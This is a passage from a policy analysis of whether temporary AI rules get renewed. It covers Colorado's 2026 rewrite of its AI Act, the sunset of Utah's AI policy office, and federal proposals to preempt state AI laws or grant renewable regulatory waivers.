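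Some changes increased the burden on firms. The new law voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of the technology, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advised clients to review their AI contracts immediately. The new law also drops the 2024 law's exemption for small businesses and its provision treating some banks as compliant if regulators already examined them under suitable guidance. However, it excludes medical devices under federal oversight and most health-care decisions by organisations that federal health-privacy law covers.

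The right to fix a violation within 60 days ends on 1 January 2030. Since it protects firms, the interest hypothesis predicts that the legislature will renew it. The attorney general must report each January, starting in 2028, on how often firms received this chance and failed to use it. This requirement expires on the same day as the right, so legislators can expect only two reports before the deadline.

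### The case for the rewrite and the objections to it

Supporters could point out that the new law removes much duplication. A lender can send one notice instead of two, and a school can use its existing procedures for student records. Holland & Knight describes such accommodations as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 law. It is also clearer to firms who is liable when a system discriminates. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the rewrite shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

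Like its replacement, the 2024 law covered only decisions with serious consequences. The two laws differ more in when firms have to act. The 2024 law required firms to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone and to keep checking, while the new duties mostly help people after an adverse decision. If software unfairly rejects older applicants, each of them can ask for a human review, but none can see that the same thing is happening to the others. An impact assessment under the 2024 law would have given the employer a reason to look for that pattern.

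EPIC objects that the rewrite removes the risk-management and assessment duties and exempts too many organisations. It also notes that individuals still can't sue under the law, although they keep their rights under existing discrimination law. The phrase "commercially reasonable" could also create a large exception if firms can refuse human review because it costs too much.

The rewrite had wide support among legislators. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes it as bipartisan. The bill's sponsors included Titone, who had refused to back the 2025 delay, and Michael Carter and William Lindstedt, who had led the rival industry-friendly effort. This is good evidence that legislators compromised, but weaker evidence that consumers got a good bargain, because people also accept a poor one when they expect the alternative to be worse.

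### Compromise or attrition

If the delays mainly allowed time for a workable compromise, we would expect the final law to fix specific practical problems while keeping most of the protection. If opponents gradually weakened the law, we would expect its supporters to give up more at each deadline and firms to ask for another delay after getting the changes they wanted.

Before the first postponement, Rodriguez's August 2025 bill already offered to replace the 2024 provisions with a law based on disclosure, so the delays did not cause the largest retreat from the original law. They may have affected the liability terms, since technology firms rejected terms that other groups had accepted and got better ones nine months later.

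Pressure on the law began much earlier, when Polis signed it while asking for changes and its sponsor then agreed to reopen it. After that, opponents had little reason to accept the 2024 terms. Rodriguez also had a personal reason to settle in 2026, because term limits made it his last year in the Senate.

Successive drafts from the working group would help show which side conceded what, and why. Figures on the cost of impact assessments would also help. If the assessments were expensive and found little discrimination, dropping them would look like a sensible correction. Colorado has no such figures from experience because it never put the 2024 law into practice.

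Both postponements fit the pending-reform hypothesis, since legislators were waiting for a revision the first time and for the attorney general's rules the second. They fit the interest hypothesis equally well. The notice duties have now moved later twice, by eleven months in total, which is enough to call the series a ratchet so far. It will end if the duties begin in January.

### Requests to move the January 2027 date

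Business groups are already asking for more time. Weiser published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, about two weeks later than scheduled in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Technology, banking and other business groups complained about the tight timetable at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

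The US Chamber of Commerce made the most specific request. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf that duties under the rules begin at least twelve months after the final version appears. Failing that, the Chamber wanted a grace period or staged dates. In his draft, Weiser kept the 1 January date and offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber correctly replied that such a statement would not bind him later, but a promise of light enforcement still gives firms part of the benefit of a postponement.

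Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC and two other organisations called the draft a positive step but told Weiser that it would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

The date will probably hold, because it is in the statute and the legislature does not begin its regular session until January. Moving it before then would take another special session or a court order. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, though EPIC thought the rewrite might leave xAI with little or nothing to challenge. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

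A separate Colorado law on chatbots is due to take effect the same day. It requires operators to estimate users' ages, tell them they are dealing with AI, protect minors from sexual content and have procedures for users at risk of suicide. Like the EU, Colorado added new AI duties in the same year that it postponed and narrowed older ones.

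## Utah's AI law and its expiry date

In 2024 Utah gave its AI law an expiry date, and in 2025, a few weeks before that date, the legislature extended it by 26 months. The date applied to a new state office and to a programme through which firms could get relief from other laws, but never to the duties on firms. The extension is therefore not a direct test of whether a legislature will renew an AI duty, and neither are the delays in the EU and Colorado, which only postponed the start of duties.

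### What the 2024 law created

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), or SB 149, required businesses subject to the state's consumer protection laws to tell customers, if asked, that they were dealing with generative AI. People in licensed occupations had to disclose this without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in writing before an exchange of messages. The state could fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation. A business couldn't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI for a false statement.

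SB 149 also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to study the technology and recommend legislation. A firm could apply to the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which might reduce its fines or give it time to fix a violation before any penalty. The firm had to show that it had the skill and money to run a test and that the benefits to consumers might outweigh the risks. The agreement limited how the firm could use its product, for example by capping the number of users, and the firm had to report any consumer harm immediately. An agreement could last 12 months and be extended once for another 12.

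The Utah Legislature's *Minutes Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) record no opposition to the bill at its hearing that February. The Salt Lake Chamber, the hospital group Intermountain Health and several technology start-ups spoke in favour. Some of them might well want an agreement themselves. The Senate then passed the bill by 26 votes to 0 and the House by 73 to 0, according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024).

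### The part that was due to expire

SB 149 took effect on 1 May 2024 and scheduled the chapter of Utah's code containing the office and the test programme for repeal on 1 May 2025. The disclosure duties were in a different chapter, which the repeal clause didn't mention. If the legislature had done nothing in 2025, the office would have closed and firms would have lost the chance to reach an agreement, but they would still have had to make the disclosures.

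Summaries of the law tend to overstate how much of it was due to expire. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the whole Act, including the disclosure duties, as due for automatic repeal. It also gives the repeal date as 7 May 2025, but the statute sets it at 1 May. The date error probably arose because 7 May was the default start date for Utah's new laws that year.

SB 149 doesn't explain why the chapter was temporary. The most likely reason is that the office was an experiment. It had to report its findings to a legislative committee by 30 November each year, so legislators would have one report before they decided whether to keep the office. This fits Gersen's argument that temporary laws give legislators time to learn.

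However, the legislature did not require a formal review. Utah keeps two lists of repeal dates, one of which is headed "Repeal Dates Requiring Committee Review" (Counsel Stack, *§ 63I-1-213*, 2026). The AI chapter is on the other list.

The rules on agreements suggest that the drafters expected the legislature to renew the chapter. A 12-month agreement signed on the day the law took effect would have run until the chapter expired, so no firm could have used the 12-month extension unless the legislature postponed that expiry.

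### The renewal in 2025

Legislators heard from the office before they renewed it. In autumn 2024 its director, Zach Boyd, and the head of the state's Department of Commerce presented a research report to the business and labour committee, whose minutes the Utah Legislature published. Eight of the 22 members were absent, including Senator Kirk Cullimore, the chief sponsor of SB 149, though he could have read the report later.

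Cullimore sponsored two bills in 2025 that moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027. The first, SB 226, mainly rewrote the disclosure duties. LegiPlex's comparison of drafts (2025) shows that the version a Senate committee approved on 14 February already included the later date. On 24 February he introduced SB 332, which only moved the date. He may have wanted to make sure the date would move even if SB 226 failed.

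SB 332 became law quickly. LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0332* (2025) shows that the Senate passed it on 3 March and that the final text was ready on 7 March, 11 days after the bill was introduced. Governor Spencer Cox had signed it by 25 March, the enactment date given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)*.

The default effective date of 7 May was six days after the chapter was due to expire. To avoid a gap, both bills let the extension take effect as soon as the governor approved it, provided that two-thirds of the members of each house had voted for the bill. SB 226 almost certainly met this condition, since the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* reports that it passed both houses unanimously. As with other combined bills, we can't tell from the vote how strongly members felt about the date itself.

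The clearest supporters of the renewal were in government. Cox said in December 2024 that the office was "revolutionizing the regulatory sphere in our country" (Sollitt, 2025, *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses*). No company or consumer group appears to have campaigned publicly over the expiry date. The firms that had supported the office in 2024 had no obvious reason to want it closed a year later.

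### Narrower duties in the same session

As the legislature extended the office, it also reduced what firms had to disclose. Cullimore told the Senate committee that his 2024 law was "a little broad" and too onerous for small businesses such as salons and barber shops, which he said don't deal with sensitive information. The table compares the original duties with those in SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025).

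| Subject | 2024 law | 2025 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Generative AI that interacts with people | Generative AI designed to simulate human conversation with consumers |
| Ordinary businesses | Disclose if the customer asks | Disclose if the customer asks clearly and unambiguously |
| Licensed occupations | Disclose whenever AI interacts with a client as part of the service | Disclose only in high-risk interactions |
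| Safe harbour | None | No enforcement action if the AI identifies itself at the start and throughout |
| Maximum administrative fine | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 per violation |
| Expiry date | None | None |

An interaction is high-risk if it involves either collecting sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or giving personal advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. A clinic's chatbot that records a patient's symptoms therefore counts even if it gives no advice. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, joins the two conditions with "and", which would make the duty much narrower than it is.

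The chart has the opposite error on the safe harbour, which protects a business from enforcement of the disclosure rules. According to the chart, the AI can identify itself either at the start or throughout the conversation, but the statute requires both. A permanent label reading "AI assistant" would probably be enough. The safe harbour may lead some businesses to disclose more than the law requires, since adding a label is easier than training a chatbot to recognise whenever a user clearly asks if it is an AI.

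The law firm Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) describes the changes as a reduction, which is right for licensed occupations. The change was small for other businesses, because they had only ever had to disclose their use of AI when a customer asked.

The legislature also added duties through HB 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025 and regulates chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide mental health therapy. Gluck's chart lists the law's main requirements. The chatbot must tell users that it is not human before they first use it, after a break of more than seven days and whenever they ask. Its supplier can't sell users' health information or use what they type to choose advertisements.

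According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Utah's first mitigation agreement under the test programme, which involved a mental health chatbot for students, helped shape HB 452, along with discussions the office had organised. This is the kind of learning Gersen had in mind, but it doesn't show that the expiry date was necessary, since a permanent office could have done the same work.

Neither the new disclosure duties nor the mental health rules appear on Utah's two lists of repeal dates for that part of the code. When legislators rewrote the disclosure duties in 2025, they put them in a separate chapter with no end date rather than in the expiring one.

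### Longer agreements and an unchanged date in 2026

In 2026 the Utah Legislature passed a general bill on expiry dates, *Sunset and Repeal Date Amendments* (SB 12), but it didn't change the AI chapter's date. The bill amends a section on the other list that is easily confused with the one containing the AI date because their numbers are similar. The office and its programme are still due to expire on 1 July 2027.

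SB 12 also gives a rough idea of how Utah treats other temporary laws. It removed one expiry date and extended 16 others, including those for the State Weed Committee and an Act that limits health-care providers' liability. Eight of the extensions were for exactly ten years, so the AI office's 26-month extension was short by comparison. SB 12 left several programmes to expire in July 2026, including the Ethnic Studies Commission and a study of glass recycling, although the legislature may have extended some of these in separate bills. Renewal therefore seems common in Utah but not automatic.

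A second bill, HB 320, did become law. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) allows firms to extend their agreements twice by 12 months instead of once, so the maximum length rose from two years to three on 6 May 2026. The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker records votes of 69 to 0 in the House and 28 to 0 in the Senate. The only vote against the bill came earlier, in a House committee.

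HB 320 also created joint interpretation agreements, in which the office and another public body tell a firm how an existing law applies to its product. Courts, schools and local governments can now take part in both kinds of agreement. The office must now regularly audit how participants use their AI. The legislature changed one of the programme's aims from encouraging the "development" of AI to its "responsible deployment".

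The longer agreements can run past the chapter's expiry date. A firm that signed one on 6 May 2026 and received both extensions would be covered until May 2029, 22 months after the chapter expires. Even a first agreement signed after 1 July 2026 could outlast the chapter. HB 320 doesn't specify what would happen to these agreements if the legislature let the chapter lapse. Firms that hold one therefore have a reason to ask for another renewal, much as copyright owners had when their interim extensions were about to run out.

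Legislators were less willing to add heavier duties. HB 438 would have regulated companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. An early version of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), required operators to make disclosures, protect users' data and take extra steps to keep children safe. The Senate rejected the bill by 15 votes to 12, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. About a week earlier, it had approved HB 320 without opposition.

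### How much weight one renewal can bear

Because the expiring chapter mostly helped firms, its renewal can't settle whether the renewal hypothesis or the interest hypothesis is right. If both hypotheses implied a 90% chance of renewal, for example, the renewal would leave their relative odds unchanged.

Some legislators may have misread the law, as several commentators did, and believed they were also saving the disclosure duties. Their votes would then be some evidence that legislators are willing to renew duties on firms, but only weak evidence that they would renew a costly rule that large AI companies oppose. The disclosure duties were light, the same legislators were narrowing them at the time, and no organised group is on record as wanting them to end.

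The pending-reform hypothesis fits slightly less well. Neither SB 226 nor SB 332 tied the new date to a larger measure, and the legislature finished rewriting the disclosure duties in the same session. The hypothesis holds only if we count the office's continuing research as preparation for a future framework.

Like the state agencies that survived their sunset reviews, the office had a director, a department that backed it and outside supporters. Its survival is therefore good evidence about small public bodies that firms like, a category that may include other state AI test programmes and the renewable waivers that some members of Congress have proposed.

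A single renewal would be weak evidence even if the chapter had imposed duties, because a legislature that renewed only half of its temporary laws would produce the same result half the time. The date has moved only once, so there is no pattern of repeated extensions.

The 2027 session, which begins in January, is the last regular one before the chapter expires on 1 July. Another short extension would suggest that legislators want to keep reviewing the programme. They could also remove the date, as Congress did with the research tax credit. A lapse would be the most surprising outcome, because legislators expanded the programme in 2026 with almost no opposition.

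## Proposed federal bans on state AI laws and renewable waivers

Utah's agreements can relieve a firm of some state rules for up to three years. Members of Congress have proposed larger protections of the same kind, including a ten-year ban on state AI laws and waivers from federal rules that a firm could keep renewing for a decade. These proposals are the closest AI counterparts to the interim copyright extensions, because firms would want to keep the protections when they expired. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026, so they are evidence of what their sponsors wanted, but not of whether a later Congress would have renewed them.

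### The Senate's rejection of a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. Members voted on the whole bill, so we can't tell how many wanted the moratorium. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee released its own version, which tied the ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new federal broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

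Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed the measure in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes their compromise, which would have cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

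The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, confirms the count. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* calls his the single yes vote, but a yes vote was to remove the moratorium.

The count overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove the measure he had championed. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a handful of Republicans, who were enough because the Democrats were united and the Republican majority was slim. Once those few had decided, the other supporters had little to gain by voting for a measure that would fail anyway, so the real margin may have been only a few votes.

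Shortening the moratorium didn't save it, although a shorter term had helped the first copyright extension in 1962. Kaminstein was worried then about the length of the suspension, so an earlier end date met part of his objection. Blackburn was more concerned about what states couldn't do while the ban was in force, and cutting it from ten years to five would do nothing more for children harmed during those five years.

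Blackburn also told MeriTalk that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed national ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. In 1962, by contrast, Congress protected copyright owners first and worked on the larger law afterwards. An unfinished reform can therefore be a reason to refuse temporary protection as well as to grant it, which the pending-reform hypothesis doesn't allow for.

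PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led most Republican governors in signing a letter against the moratorium. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to Congress against it.

### Renewable waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Ten weeks after the vote, Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would relax federal rules instead of blocking state ones. It would direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to run a test programme in which AI firms could operate without following certain federal regulations.

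A firm would apply to the OSTP's director for a waiver or modification of a particular rule. The agency responsible for the rule would review the application, including the firm's plans to reduce foreseeable risks, and decide whether to approve it. If the agency refused, the firm could appeal to the OSTP, which would make the final decision, according to an analysis published by Lawfare. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz proposes program to waive federal regulations* reports that a waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times.

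LegisLetter's *S. 2750* (2025), a summary of the bill, adds that the OSTP would have a year after enactment to start the programme, which would end 12 years after it was established. Congress could reauthorise it before then.

Suppose Congress had passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the OSTP took the full year to start the programme. It would then run from 1 July 2028 to 1 July 2040. A firm that received a two-year waiver on 1 January 2029 could use its four renewals as follows:

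| Decision | Date | Waiver lasts until | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First waiver | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2031 | Two years |
| First renewal | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2033 | Four years |
| Second renewal | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2035 | Six years |
| Third renewal | 1 January 2035 | 1 January 2037 | Eight years |
| Fourth renewal | 1 January 2037 | 1 January 2039 | Ten years |

The length of a typical waiver would depend heavily on the chance of renewal. If each renewal had an 80% chance, about 41% of firms would keep their waivers for the full ten years, and the average waiver would last 6.7 years. At 95%, about 81% would reach ten years. These figures assume that every firm asks for every renewal, although some would change or abandon their products.

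Renewing a waiver would also be much easier than extending a copyright. Congress had to pass nine laws to keep old copyrights in force until 1976, while each renewal would need only a decision within the executive branch. But a president who disliked the programme could have renewals refused just as easily, and the five decisions in the example would fall in three presidential terms.

The programme's own end date would give firms a second reason to seek more time. In the example, a firm that received its first waiver after 1 July 2030 could not use all ten years before the programme closed. Late applicants would therefore have a strong reason to ask Congress to reauthorise the programme, as would any firm that wanted to test something new.

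Michael Kratsios, the OSTP's director, told a Senate hearing that such programmes give innovators "regulatory clarity and certainty". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that he and Cruz ultimately wanted to stop states from imposing conflicting rules, although the waivers would cover federal rules.

Opponents were more worried about how long the exemptions would last. The Lawfare analysis describes a mechanism for escaping federal rules temporarily "and perhaps permanently", and the National Consumer Law Center joined a letter against waivers of up to a decade (NCLC's *Letter opposing S.2750*). The bill partly addresses the fear of permanence by limiting renewals to four, a kind of limit that the nine interim copyright laws didn't have. But Congress could later remove the limit, and firms that had built products around their waivers would be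 well placed to ask for that.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it, 10 September 2025, and LegisLetter lists no later action.

### From a three-year ban to one with no end date

On 4 June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this ban would have expired after three years.

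The draft combined the ban with federal duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent verifiers to check their compliance twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have licensed the verifiers, but its authority would also have ended after three years.

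The matching time limits might have helped balance the interests at renewal. If firms sought to renew the ban on state laws, their opponents could have insisted on renewing the federal oversight too. But Congress could have renewed the ban alone, and a group that wanted only the ban would have had a strong reason to propose that.

Supporters mainly wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Erin Houchin, a Republican backer of the draft, warned that fifty different state laws could leave the United States behind China (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). She added that the draft would keep Congress engaged as the technology changed. An expiry date helps keep Congress engaged, as Gersen argues of temporary laws in general. It also reassures states that they would recover their powers if Congress did nothing.

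Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban on state laws a "generational mistake" and argued that states had protected families while Congress stalled. A Congress that had stalled on national rules might also extend the ban rather than let dozens of state laws take effect at once. This is a reasonable fear, because the internet tax moratorium began with a three-year limit and became permanent. But most objections to the AI bans concern the harm they would do while in force, so they would apply even if Congress let the bans expire on time.

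The draft also shows that a temporary protection for firms can be hard to renew. One clause would have extended until 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of unrelated objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

Obernolte and Trahan dropped the three-year limit before introducing a bill, so they never had to defend it at renewal. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, with Trahan as a sponsor. *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same framework. The bill's ban on state laws has no expiry date, according to its text (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and the accompanying summary, both published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

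The new ban is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate firms that use AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets.

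Congress enacted neither version, so it would be misleading to call this a temporary ban that became permanent. The sponsors may also have had a good reason for the change. An end date matters more for a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws than for a ban that comes with lasting federal rules on the same subjects. The summary gives no end date for developers' main duties either.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the first order would lapse within 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point. This would make renewal harder than it was for copyright, where committees could recommend another extension because the reasons for the last one still applied.

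The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, but not until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take the work. It requires licensing rules within 180 days of enactment but sets no deadline for the first licence. If the government were slow to issue that licence, the duty would start later without a vote. The European Commission's conditional start date for high-risk AI rules had the same weakness, but the Commission also proposed a latest date.

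The bill would also let officials raise, but not lower, the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which its duties apply. They would review these levels at least every two years, so the law could come to cover fewer companies over time but not more, unless Congress amended it. This is closer to a ratchet than anything in the bill's treatment of dates. The rule has a practical case, because computing costs fall and a fixed threshold could eventually catch small companies whose models pose little risk.

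| Proposal | Protection for firms | Length | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ban on state AI regulation | Ten years | Senate removed it |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Ban with more exemptions | Five years | Deal collapsed |
| SANDBOX Act, September 2025 | Waivers from federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten | Not enacted |
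| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ban on state laws about developing AI models | Three years | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on new state duties in three areas | No end date | Not enacted |

### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their investors funded campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. In *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. By 6 November 2026, groups that favour light regulation and a single federal law had spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence had spent $44.4 million.

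The main industry group, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that wants binding rules for the most advanced AI developers. Teachers' unions and AI-industry employees funded a separate group that campaigned against industry-backed candidates.

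Opponents of the 1998 copyright extension had no such industry backing. AI developers did organise, as Olson's theory predicts for a small group, but not all for the same purpose. The interest hypothesis is hard to apply to a federal ban on state laws unless we decide which companies count as the affected group. We can't infer Anthropic's position on each bill even from its donation, since a company can want strict federal rules and still prefer them to fifty sets of state rules.

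The money is also weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, while all ten candidates targeted by the two groups most hostile to the industry lost. Most of those ten were Republicans in a very bad year for the party, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, which would have roughly closed the spending gap between the two sides.

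Campaign spending is only part of the effort to influence Congress. In June 2026, Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the June draft but told its sponsors that the auditing rules were too aggressive. Federal lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but don't divide its spending among them, so they don't show exactly how much it spent lobbying on AI.

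### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The elections made a ban without federal duties much less likely. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) projected in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

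Hashim predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models and a narrower ban on state laws. This is plausible, but President Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto, which on those projections would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act.

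The existing bills will die when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation, and the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such action and argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). These actions seldom come up for renewal, because an executive order normally lasts until a president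 revokes it and a court ruling against a state law has no expiry date.

### The White House deadlines

The administration has preferred voluntary agreements for its own safety rules. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

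The administration's AI task force met the companies in December and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

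None of these dates had arrived by early December. The companies have some reason to meet them, because a visible failure would help members of the new Congress who want binding rules. But if a company is late, nobody has to pass a law to give it more time. The public may not learn of the delay unless the company or the White House announces it.
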